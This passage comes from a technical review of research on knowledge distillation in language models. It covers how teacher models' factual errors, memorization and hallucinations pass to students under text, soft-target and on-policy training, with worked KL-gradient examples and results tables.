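All of the training solutions in that condition were wrong, as in Cho's most extreme mixture, but the students' performance did not collapse. The difference probably comes from what the wrong texts contain. A long solution that goes wrong at one step still mostly demonstrates well how to break up a problem, and the student can work out the answer itself. Yu and colleagues conclude that the students learn ways of reasoning more than facts, which makes this a case where copying a teacher's manner without its knowledge is useful.

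I don't expect this to carry over to birth years. The wrong answer "1874" has no sound steps around it, and the student can't work out the correct year, 1871, from Wrede's name. The results of these experiments also don't include an inherited-error rate for facts. A student can learn hundreds of false dates without lowering its benchmark average if the benchmark doesn't cover them.

### Hallucinations in translation students

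Translation lets researchers see more closely what passes from teacher to student, because they can compare every output with a source sentence. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) used five language pairs, with 12 million to 48 million sentence pairs for each. They trained a large teacher on the original translations and had it retranslate all the source sentences. They then trained a smaller student on the teacher's translations and a baseline of the same size as the student on the original ones.

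Dankers and Raunak measured two kinds of memorization. The first is how often a model reproduces the original translation exactly. The second, extractive memorization, is the share of those exact copies that the model can produce after seeing at most 75% of the source sentence. For example, both teacher and student translated the Polish for "the Trinidad and Tobago team" as "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", although the part about football had been cut off.

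They also counted two kinds of hallucination. In a natural hallucination, the model gives the same translation for at least five source sentences, which suggests that the output does not depend on the source. In an oscillatory hallucination, the model repeats a pair of words ten times or more. One student translated a sentence about stewards publishing revelations into German that repeated "in der Regel" ("as a rule") over and over, while its teacher translated the sentence normally.

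The rates in the table are averages over the five language pairs. The last column is the average of the relative changes within each pair, so it doesn't exactly match the ratio of the columns before it.

| Measure | Teacher | Student | Baseline | Student vs. baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of original translations | 18.4% | 15.7% | 15.2% | +3.4% |
| Extractive memorization (share of exact copies) | 2.10% | 1.25% | 0.83% | +57% |
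| Natural hallucinations | 1.01% | 0.99% | 0.89% | +13.8% |
| Oscillatory hallucinations | 0.017% | 0.041% | 0.033% | +31% |

The student memorized more of the original translations than the baseline did, even though the baseline trained on all of them and the student's training data contained only the 18.4% that its teacher reproduced.

The teacher has the highest rate of natural hallucinations, the baseline has the lowest, and the student falls in between. One would expect this order if the student had inherited some of the teacher's hallucinations, but the rates alone don't show whether it repeats the same ones. Inheritance alone can't explain the student's rate of oscillatory hallucinations, because the teacher produces the fewest. That rate seems to depend on how the teacher generates the training text. The teacher had picked the most likely token at each step, and when Dankers and Raunak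 used a wider beam search instead, the student's oscillatory rate fell below the baseline's.

Both kinds are extreme failures of faithfulness. None of these numbers measures how often a student gives a wrong date because its teacher did.

The teacher's text also helped where the original translations were poor (some belonged to a different sentence). There, the student translated better than both the baseline and the teacher. The teacher had already cleaned up some of the bad examples, and the student reproduced little of what remained. The student also copied very little from the translations in which the teacher had least confidence. This is mildly encouraging for factual errors because it suggests that those a teacher is least confident about may be the hardest to pass on. It gives no reason to expect the same of errors the teacher makes confidently.

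Dankers and Raunak then briefly retrained each teacher on 500,000 examples that it had translated confidently and almost exactly as in the original data. Students of the retrained teachers had 59% fewer oscillatory hallucinations and about the same translation quality.

### Do distilled language models memorize less?

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web texts, then used it to train a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same texts by probability matching. Their baseline was another 1.4-billion-parameter model trained directly on the texts. They counted a text as memorized if the model, given the text's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

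| Share of texts memorized | Student | Baseline | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

In all three families, the student memorized less than half as much as the baseline. Most of what the Pythia student memorized was easy material, such as repetitive text, that the teacher and the baseline had also memorized.

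Borkar and colleagues also looked for texts that the student could only have memorized through its teacher, by counting those that both teacher and student had memorized but the baseline had not. This test is similar to the inherited-error measure, but it uses real web text instead of false answers. The Pythia teacher had memorized 1,955 texts that the baseline hadn't, and the student inherited only 18 of them (0.9%).

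They repeated the experiment with sequence-level distillation. The teacher generated a continuation of the first 50 tokens of each text, and a new student trained on the results. This student's overall memorization rate was the same, 0.07%, but it inherited 50 of the teacher's texts instead of 18. The paper's headline figure, that training on text passes on 2.7 times as many teacher-specific examples as probability matching, comes from this comparison. The direction makes sense, since a written text gives the student one token to match at each position instead of a spread of probabilities, but even 50 is only about 2.6% of the texts that could have been inherited.

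One study finds that distillation increases memorization, and the other finds that it cuts memorization by more than half. Both compare the student with a model of the same size trained on the original data, so a difference in baselines doesn't explain the disagreement. The training method can't explain much of it either, because the Pythia student trained on text memorized as little overall as the one trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

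Exposure to the original data doesn't determine what a student memorizes either. The Pythia teacher could reproduce about 3,300 of the web texts, so the student trained on its text saw the relevant part of each in its original form. That student memorized about 720 of them, while the baseline, which had also seen them, memorized about 1,370.

The tasks are a more likely cause. A translator works from a source sentence, and a short one may have only one natural translation. A model that translates better will therefore match the original translation more often without having memorized anything, and the students in Dankers and Raunak's study did translate better than the baselines. This could easily account for the 3.4% rise in exact copies. It is a less convincing explanation for the 57% rise in extractive memorization, where the model sees only part of the source.

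The two studies also trained their models differently. Borkar and colleagues started from pretrained models and trained on the same million texts four times, which gives a baseline many chances to memorize them. Repeated passes over a fixed set of teacher texts can cause students to overfit too. Dankers and Raunak trained translation models from scratch on far more data. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

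In both studies, the student memorized less than its teacher, and training on the teacher's text passed on some material that the student would probably not have picked up otherwise. The Pythia result is the closer match for a language model distilled from another language model. But its low inheritance rate is a poor guide to how often a student picks up false facts, because a student has to reproduce 50 tokens in a row to count as having memorized a text, and it needs only one token to repeat that Wrede was born in 1874.

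## What happens to facts when a student copies the teacher's probabilities?

A student that exactly copies the teacher's probabilities for Tomas Wrede's birth year will still output 1874 more often than the true year, 1871, but it will also keep the teacher's uncertainty. Copying these probabilities is probably better than training on the teacher's written answer, and worse than training on a reliable text with the correct year.

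### Forward and reverse KL

At each position, a language model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Let $q_i$ be the teacher's probability for token $i$, $p_i$ the student's probability and $z_i$ the student's logit. Forward KL and reverse KL are

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

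Forward and reverse KL divergence both measure the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and both are zero when the two match exactly. Forward KL weights the gap by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the student gives low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights the gap by the student's probabilities, so it is large when the student gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. A small student that can't match its teacher everywhere tends to spread its probability too widely under forward KL and to concentrate it on a few of the teacher's most likely tokens under reverse KL.

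Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-q_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_i}=p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

For ordinary training on a token $x$ from a text, the gradient is $p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=x]$.

Suppose a question has a true answer, a common false answer and a remainder, and the student currently does better on it than the teacher:

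| | True | False | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradient, forward KL | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Gradient, reverse KL | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Gradient, true token from a text | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Training lowers a logit when its gradient is positive, so either form of KL makes the true answer less likely. Subtracting the whole gradient once lowers the student's probability for the true answer from 50% to about 42% with both forms, whereas one step on the true token raises it to 68%. If the student trains until it matches the teacher's probabilities, the false answer becomes its most likely one.

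The same training helps the student when the teacher knows more. If the two swapped probabilities, training would raise the student's probability for the true answer from 30% toward 50%. In both cases, the student moves toward the teacher's level of knowledge on that question but not beyond it.

Developers often mix the two kinds of target, with a weight $\alpha$ on the teacher's probabilities and $1-\alpha$ on the token in the text. At $\alpha=0.5$, the gradient on the true answer in the example is the average of −0.50 and 0.20, which is −0.15. The true answer still gains, but the gradient is less than a third as large as in ordinary training.

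Forward and reverse KL differ more when the student hasn't learned the fact. Suppose the student gives the true answer 1%, the false one 79% and the rest 20%, and the teacher's probabilities are as before. The gradient on the true answer is −0.29 for forward KL but only −0.04 for reverse KL. The reverse KL gradient for each answer is multiplied by the student's probability for that answer, so the student learns slowly about answers to which it gives low probability.

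A common shortcut can also make true answers less likely. Storing the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, so developers often keep only the $k$ most likely tokens and set the rest to zero. Yuan, Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Let the Data Decide* that when a token in the text is outside the teacher's top $k$, its target becomes zero, so forward KL pushes the student's probability for it down, however low it already is. In a sample of a billion training tokens, 1.2% fell outside the teacher's top 256, and 28% differed from the teacher's most likely token. Obscure names and dates seem more likely than most tokens to fall outside the top $k$, although the paper doesn't break the figures down that way.

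### The case for copying probabilities

There is a good theoretical argument for soft targets, as researchers call the teacher's probabilities. Suppose 90% of the texts that mention an event date it to March and 10% to April. A student that trains on one text at a time gets a noisy signal, and a student that trains on "90% March, 10% April" gets the average at once. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove a version of this for generalized linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Training on the teacher's predictions leads to the same final weights as training on the original labels, but with less random error along the way. If $C$ and $C'$ are the amounts of gradient noise with the original labels and with the teacher's predictions, then

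$$C-C'\;\succeq\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\,vv^\top\big]$$

where $v$ holds the inputs that the student sees and $\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$ is how much the label $y$ varies for a given full input $x$. The benefit is greatest where labels vary most.

The theorem assumes that the teacher's prediction is the true average for every input. This corresponds to zero bias in the regression formula for teacher noise, so the proof does not cover cases where the teacher is wrong.

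Ordinary training treats the next token in a text as the only right one, even where several would do. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that this makes models overconfident and more prone to hallucinate, and that training on a teacher's probabilities should correct this.

They tested this on three pairs of models: Llama 2 (a 13-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student), Llama 3.1 (70 billion and 8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion and 7 billion). They fine-tuned each student on Dolly, a general set of instructions and responses, with and without a loss term for matching the teacher's probabilities. The Llama 2 student also trained on text generated by its teacher. The students then summarized news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM.

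The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the heaviest teacher weight tried for each pair. Factual consistency comes from a classifier that checks whether the article supports the summary. Factual rate comes from another classifier, which uses how much the model attended to the article while writing the summary.

| Student | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSUM | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSUM |
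|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.3 → 87.7% | 73.8 → 76.2% | 94.8 → 93.9% | 91.2 → 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5 → 93.8% | 79.2 → 80.9% | 80.7 → 78.0% | 59.1 → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3 → 92.5% | 76.0 → 77.6% | 89.5 → 90.2% | 71.6 → 73.6% |

Of the two hallucination measures, factual consistency rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, while factual rate rose in three and fell in three. Word overlap with a reference summary changed by less than a point in either direction. The consistency gains are larger on XSUM, where they exceed the typical variation between training runs. On CNN/Daily Mail, two of the three gains do not. The improvement is probably real, but it is small, and factual rate doesn't consistently show it.

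In the paper's example, an article reports that the rugby player Josh Strauss is to join Sale Sharks. The ordinary Qwen student ignored the news and wrote a short history of the club. The distilled student stuck to the article, which is a big improvement, but it added that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract". The article as printed in the paper doesn't give the length of the contract. Nguyen and colleagues call the addition a minor refinement, but it looks like a hallucination by their own definition.

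These results all concern faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether their students became more factually accurate, and they warn that a student may inherit its teacher's hallucinations. Yu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Simultaneous Machine Translation*, also report fewer hallucinations after distillation, but they too measure faithfulness. Their student starts translating before the sentence has ended and learns from a teacher that is given the whole sentence. Having more of the source helps the teacher translate, but the teacher has no such advantage on a question about Wrede.

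The memorization results give another reason to expect soft targets to reduce overconfidence. Borkar and colleagues looked at 696 texts that their Pythia teacher and baseline had both memorized but the distilled student had not. The baseline gave these texts high probability even though its next-token predictions had high entropy. They call this forced memorization, meaning that the model is too small to predict the text confidently, but training on single tokens pushes it to reproduce the text anyway. The distilled student was just as uncertain about these texts and didn't reproduce them.

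This helps when the text is private or wrong. But a model also has to memorize true facts that follow no pattern, such as birth years, and a training method that lets a small model remain uncertain may also keep it from learning them.

A teacher's probabilities can also convey information about examples the student never sees. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025), teachers memorized random data, in which no pattern links one example to another. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the examples then got some of the others right, and in some cases all of them. If language models behaved the same way, a student could pick up a false date from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, and no filter on the training questions would catch it. Nobody has shown this for facts in a language model, and the Pythia student picked up very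 little of what only its teacher had memorized.

### Pre-training and mid-training

The most direct evidence on factual recall comes from *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026). Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training in which the model keeps predicting text, but from a smaller and better collection. In this experiment, the text comes from a corpus of web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, math problems and other sources, and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. The student can therefore learn from the corpus token, the teacher's probabilities or a mix of both.

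The student was a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and the teachers were OLMo-2 Instruct models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For pre-training, He and colleagues started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. For mid-training, they took a student already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more. Both stages used the same mixture of text, so the mixture can't explain a difference between them. He and colleagues tried forward and reverse KL, with several values of $\alpha$ from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (teacher only).

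They measured factual recall with TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the model writes the answer without seeing options. In pre-training, a moderate amount of forward-KL distillation improved both recall and reasoning. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but every distilled student recalled fewer facts than the student trained without distillation, regardless of the teacher, the form of KL or the value of $\alpha$.

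The student averaged 27.2% over the three tests before mid-training and 30.3% after ordinary mid-training. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher and $\alpha=0.5$, it averaged 29.0% after forward-KL distillation and 28.5% after reverse-KL distillation. Distillation didn't make the student forget facts overall, but the student gained 1.8 points with forward KL, compared with 3.1 from ordinary mid-training.

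The teacher's own ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The 7-billion-parameter teacher averages 41.5% on the same tests, far above the student. (The 1-billion-parameter teacher knows about as much as the student, so there was little for it to pass on.)

A developer who measured knowledge only with multiple-choice tests would have missed the problem. On six tests of knowledge and common sense, the student averaged 47.0% after forward-KL distillation, compared with 41.3% after ordinary mid-training. Before mid-training, it scored 26.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, so part of the improvement may come from learning to handle the multiple-choice format.

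He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 student and a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. The results were noisier, but distillation again helped recall in pre-training and held it back in mid-training.

### Why distillation slows factual recall

He and colleagues attribute this to their teachers' entropy, which is lower on math and instruction data than on general text. When a teacher's entropy is low, its most probable token is also more likely to match the one in the corpus. The teacher therefore gives clear and mostly correct targets for the steps of a calculation, and vaguer ones for names and dates.

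They then sorted the test questions into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. They counted a fact as learned if the student's most likely first token matched that of an accepted answer. By the end of pre-training, a student trained without a teacher had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% of those in the highest. This makes sense if entropy partly measures obscurity, since facts that are rare in the training text are hard for both models. By mid-training, the facts the student still has to learn are mostly those the teacher is least sure about.

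The last step is the strength of the training signal. Let $A$ be the set of first tokens of accepted answers. With a mix of corpus tokens and forward KL, the upward push on the true answer is

$$g=(1-\alpha)\big(1-p(A)\big)+\alpha\tau\big(q^{\tau}(A)-p^{\tau}(A)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that flattens both models' probabilities (He and colleagues set it to 2), and $p^{\tau}$ and $q^{\tau}$ are the flattened versions. The push in ordinary training is $1-p(A)$.

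If the student gives the true answer almost no probability and $\alpha=0.5$, the distilled student gets about $0.5+q^{\tau}(A)$ times the ordinary training signal for that answer. If the teacher gives the answer 80% probability after flattening, the multiplier is 1.3, so distillation teaches the fact faster than the corpus alone. At 2%, the multiplier is 0.52. He et al. measured about half the ordinary signal for the highest-entropy facts, with either form of KL.

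The figure of one half comes mostly from the choice of $\alpha$. When the teacher term adds nothing, only the corpus term remains, with weight $1-\alpha$, so at $\alpha=0.3$ the student would keep 70% of the ordinary signal. The signal can also drop below that fraction when the student already gives the true answer more probability than the teacher does. In the worked example, it was 30% of the ordinary signal at $\alpha=0.5$.

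The results by group mostly fit this account. In pre-training, forward KL beat ordinary training on the two lowest-entropy groups and lost its advantage as entropy rose. Reverse KL did worse than ordinary training on every group, perhaps because an untrained student gives every answer a tiny probability, so it learns little from the reverse gradient. In mid-training, both forms fell furthest behind on high-entropy facts.

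Even if the teacher never outputs a falsehood, its uncertainty is enough to slow the student's learning, because the teacher's probabilities replace a corpus token that was correct.

### Switch Distillation

The remedy that He and colleagues propose, Switch Distillation, copies the teacher only where its entropy is low. In each batch of text, the training program ranks the tokens by the teacher's entropy. On the lowest 20%, the student matches the teacher's probabilities by reverse KL. On the other 80%, it trains on the corpus token as usual. (A related method for on-policy distillation keeps the teacher everywhere and changes the form of KL according to its confidence.)

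The table gives average scores with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Post-training was the same for every student and involved no further distillation.

| Mid-training method | Reasoning, after mid-training | Recall, after mid-training | Reasoning, after post-training | Recall, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.1% | 30.3% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Forward KL | 36.1% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
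| Reverse KL | 38.8% | 28.5% | 44.4% | 27.2% |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7% | 29.3% | 50.6% | 28.2% |

Before post-training, Switch Distillation has by far the best reasoning score but loses one point of recall. After post-training, it has the best score on both. Results are similar with the 13-billion-parameter teacher, with recall of 29.3% before post-training and 28.9% after.

The recall gap closed largely because the ordinary student lost 2.8 points in post-training, nearly everything it had gained in mid-training, while the Switch student lost only 1.1. None of the Switch student's leads on the three recall tests is statistically significant after post-training, so it is safer to say that its deficit disappeared than that the method improves factual recall.

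Choosing tokens by entropy seems to matter much more for reasoning than for facts. When He and colleagues chose 20% of the tokens at random instead, reasoning fell by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8. In another variation, they copied the teacher only where its first choice matched the corpus. Recall fell by 5.1 points, even though this method left out the teacher's visible mistakes, and the paper doesn't explain why.

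Part of the remaining deficit comes from how the method weights tokens. It averages the two groups separately, which gives each token in the smaller, teacher-led group four times the basic weight of a corpus token. With equal weights, recall rose by about a point, to the level of ordinary mid-training. Reasoning fell by 5.4 points to about 39%, still far above the 26% from ordinary mid-training. A developer who cares most about facts would probably prefer equal weights.

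Switch Distillation has no protection against confident errors. If the teacher gave 1874 a probability of 95%, its entropy would be low, and the student would copy 1874 even if an obituary in the corpus gave 1871. Yuan and colleagues point out more generally that entropy can't distinguish a teacher whose prediction matches the text from one that confidently predicts something else. One variation that He and colleagues tried might help, because it kept the corpus token as a target even where the student copied the teacher. It hardly changed the average scores.

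The method also needs a corpus that developers can trust more than the teacher on the tokens where the teacher is uncertain. Developers usually have one in mid-training, but a developer who starts with a list of questions and a teacher has only the teacher's own answers to use. In the Wrede example, the student would then train on "1874" as the single correct token, which is worse than matching the teacher's probabilities.

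### A conflicting result, and sharper targets

Yuan and colleagues at Baidu found nearly the reverse pattern. They trained two copies of a 24-billion-parameter student on the same 100 billion tokens. One copy was trained to predict the corpus tokens, and the other to match the top 256 probabilities of its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, using forward KL.

| Test | Before | Corpus tokens | Teacher's probabilities |
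|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54.2% | 54.7% | 55.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 39.0% | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| MATH | 40.2% | 43.4% | 40.6% |

Here distillation was slightly better for factual recall and clearly worse for hard math and exam questions.

The students' histories could account for much of the difference in reasoning. The Baidu student had already been distilled on 1.4 trillion tokens, and another round barely changed its scores on MMLU-Pro and MATH. It may have had little left to learn from a similar teacher but still something to learn from the corpus, two thirds of which was math and code. The student trained by He and colleagues started at 3% on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, and its teacher scored 79%. The difference in factual recall is harder to explain, but it is less than a point on a single test, which is weak evidence against the OLMo-2 and SmolLM2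 results.

The two studies do agree that factual recall seems to benefit from sharper targets. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the teacher's most probable token at each position, the TriviaQA score rose from 55.5% to 56.1%. When He and colleagues did the same on the tokens that Switch Distillation takes from the teacher, recall rose by 1.3 points but reasoning fell by 6.4.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, offer a possible reason. Across seven teacher–student pairs, they found that training on a mix of the teacher's probabilities and single tokens sampled from the teacher worked better than training on the probabilities alone. They note that some positions allow many tokens, such as "excellent" or "great", while others allow only one, such as a plus sign in a derivation. Where only one token is right, a student that copies the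 teacher's probabilities keeps some probability on tokens that ruin the answer. Their tests covered reasoning and coding, not recall, but a birth year also allows only one token.

Sharper targets help only when the teacher's first choice is right, which in Wrede's case it isn't.

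## Does training on the student's own text limit the harm?

On-policy distillation trains a student to continue from its own mistakes, which a fixed set of teacher answers can't do, but it doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher wrongly treats 1874 as the most likely birth year for Tomas Wrede, it will do so whether the teacher or the student wrote "Tomas Wrede was born in".

### How the procedure works

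In each round of training, the student writes an answer to a prompt, sampling each token from its own probabilities. The teacher then gives its own next-token probabilities at every position in the answer, based on the prompt and what the student has written up to that point. The training program moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the updated student writes new answers for the next round. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to a chess engine that grades every move in a game.

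On-policy distillation needs less computing time than reinforcement learning because it gives the student feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives a single score for a whole answer. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a report on the Qwen3 models in which on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the computing time.

Exposure bias is a student's lack of practice with its own mistakes. Song and Zheng trace the on-policy remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method for learning from an expert's demonstrations. If a learner makes errors at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's path, its worst-case total error over $T$ steps grows as $\epsilon T^2$, because one early error can lead to errors at every later step. DAgger slows this growth by asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached, provided that the expert can recover from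 the learner's mistakes.

This matters a lot for a long math solution but very little for a birth year, because the student is unlikely to get the few words before the year wrong.

Many versions of the method score only the token the student wrote. The score is

$$r_t=\log\frac{q(y_t)}{p(y_t)}$$

where $q(y_t)$ and $p(y_t)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token. Training makes the token more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. On average, this has the same effect as reverse KL, the measure that weights the gap by the student's probabilities.

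Suppose the student writes Wrede's true birth year, 1871, after giving it a probability of 40%. The teacher gives it only 18%, so the score is $\log(0.18/0.40)\approx-0.8$, and training makes the true year less likely. If the student instead writes 1874, which it gives 5% and the teacher gives 22%, the score is about +1.5, and training makes that false year more likely. A wild guess such as 1780 would get a very negative score. Training therefore discourages errors that the teacher wouldn't make, but it can teach the student the teacher's own errors.

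### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether a student can get closer to its teacher while moving away from the truth. They used another language model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, as a stand-in for the truth and called it the oracle. They trained a teacher and a student on a small set of the oracle's answers, then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a much larger set of prompts. The teachers and students were T5 models with 77 million to 800 million parameters. The tasks were summarizing news articles (XSum), translating English into German (WMT-14) and following instructions (Natural Instructions).

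In the main experiment, a 250-million-parameter student made 50 passes over a fixed set of summaries written by an 800-million-parameter teacher. On prompts outside the training set, the student got closer to the teacher throughout training, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

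The student's distance from the oracle didn't start rising when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers for each batch, so the benefit of fresh text doesn't depend on the student writing it. A fixed dataset was also safe for one to three passes. With the total number of answers held constant, using fewer prompts with more answers each made teacher hacking worse. Keeping all the prompts and adding a second or third answer to each reduced it.

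They also identify a warning sign that developers can check without an oracle. When the student trains on fresh text, its distance from the teacher falls along a straight line on a log-log plot against training time. With a fixed dataset, the curve departs from that line when teacher hacking begins.

Because the oracle is a language model, the experiment measures distances between probability distributions and doesn't count false statements. A student could move closer to the oracle by copying its phrasing, or even its errors. Fresh text also can't help where the student starts closer to the truth than its teacher, as with the student that gave 1871 a probability of 40%.

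### Random noise in the teacher

On-policy training has a clearer advantage when the teacher's errors are random. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model the teacher as a correct expert that, with probability $\eta$ at each token, draws from a noise distribution instead. They prove that a student learning from fixed teacher texts of $H$ tokens may need a number of texts that grows as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With 1% noise and 1,000 tokens, only about one text in 23,000 contains no noise. If the student writes the text and consults the noisy teacher at each step, the number grows only polynomially with $H$. One reason is that the teacher's random errors no longer become part of the prefix for later tokens.

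Their experiments support the theory. They used a task of adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% noise, and school math problems with a teacher sampling at a very high temperature. On both, their version of on-policy distillation did much better than training on fixed teacher text.

The proof doesn't cover a teacher that prefers a false answer. When the student doesn't know what the noise looks like, the number of samples it needs depends on

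$$\frac{1}{\big(1-\eta(1+\rho)\big)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any one token. The expression inside the outer brackets is the smallest lead that the true token can have over a false one, and the guarantee breaks down as it approaches zero. In Wrede's case the true year trails by four points, so on-policy training has the same problem as a majority vote.

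### Which facts reach the student?

Few on-policy studies measure factual recall. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tests it most directly, using invented facts in random lookup tables, where no entry can be worked out from the others. The student learned 20 tables, and its teacher learned five more. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, students based on four different models correctly answered an average of 13% of questions about the teacher's five extra tables. When the teacher instead had a new skill, combining known facts in a branching calculation, the students averaged 79% on calculations with unfamiliar structures.

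Tang and Yang then changed the direction of the KL and the source of the text in two of the models. These are the shares of questions about the new tables that the students answered correctly:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, student's text | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Forward KL, student's text | 54.1% | 94.1% |
| Forward KL, teacher's text | 54.1% | 93.0% |

With forward KL, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made almost no difference. The choice between forward and reverse KL mattered far more, as reverse KL's weak signal for unlikely tokens would suggest.

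The result with reverse KL was similar for 809 real questions about events in 2026. A teacher trained on the answers got 84.6% right. Its student got 11.3% right before distillation and 9.6% after, a difference of 13 questions that could easily be due to chance. On competition math, a different teacher raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%. Tang and Yang didn't try forward KL on the real questions, so the evidence that it works better for facts in on-policy training comes from the invented questions.

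The facts the teachers had to pass on were correct, but a student trained with reverse KL should be just as slow to learn a falsehood that is new to it. That slowness would protect the student, but it also keeps out the teacher's correct facts.

*ErrOPD* tested this with teachers that ended a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, an error their students almost never made. Over 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. But when training with reverse KL ran five times longer, three of eight Qwen3 students made the error about as often as the teacher. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps.

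If false facts behave like these formatting errors, the protection will be weakest for plausible falsehoods. A student whose predictions for Wrede's birth year are uncertain may well give 1874 a probability above 0.11% before distillation begins. On-policy training with reverse KL could then reinforce a mistake that both models tend to make, while passing on few of the teacher's less plausible ones.

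A standard test could also miss the inherited error. The Qwen3 students' lists were nearly all valid when the students always chose their most likely token, but the error appeared at about the teacher's rate when they sampled. A developer checking for inherited falsehoods should therefore sample several answers to each question.

### When the student's text misleads the teacher

A false claim early in the student's answer can also change which words the teacher favors later. Suppose the student writes that Wrede was born in 1880 and then starts a sentence about his age when his first bridge opened in 1901. A teacher that assigns the highest probability to the correct birth year would favor "30" in its own text, but after the student's sentence it may favor "21", which fits a birth year of 1880. In that case, training steers the student away from the wrong birth year but also toward an age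 calculated from it.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how far a teacher's guidance can deteriorate. Their teacher was a copy of the student (Qwen3-4B) with the correct solution in its prompt. On 200 simple math problems, they checked how often the teacher's most likely token matched the next token of the solution. The rate was 80.4% when the prefix came from the solution. It fell steadily as they replaced more of the prefix with random tokens, reaching 3.8% when they had replaced all of it. When the prefix was text from a student not yet trained on the task, the rate was 6.5%.

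These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A prefix of random tokens is unlike anything a student would normally write. The measure also compares tokens by position, so if the student's text is one word longer than the solution, even a sensible next token can count as wrong.

Checking final answers is a fairer test. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teachers completed students' partial solutions to competition math problems. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

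| Share of student's solution kept | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |

Qwen3-4B lost more than half its accuracy when it continued from the middle of a student's solution. Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't have the teachers continue their own partial solutions, so they can't separate the effect of the student's text from the effects of a long prefix or a harder remaining step. They then trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning to finish students' solutions. Its accuracy from the halfway point rose to 49.9%, and a student distilled from it averaged 35.3% on the benchmarks, compared with 31.5% for one distilled from the original teacher.

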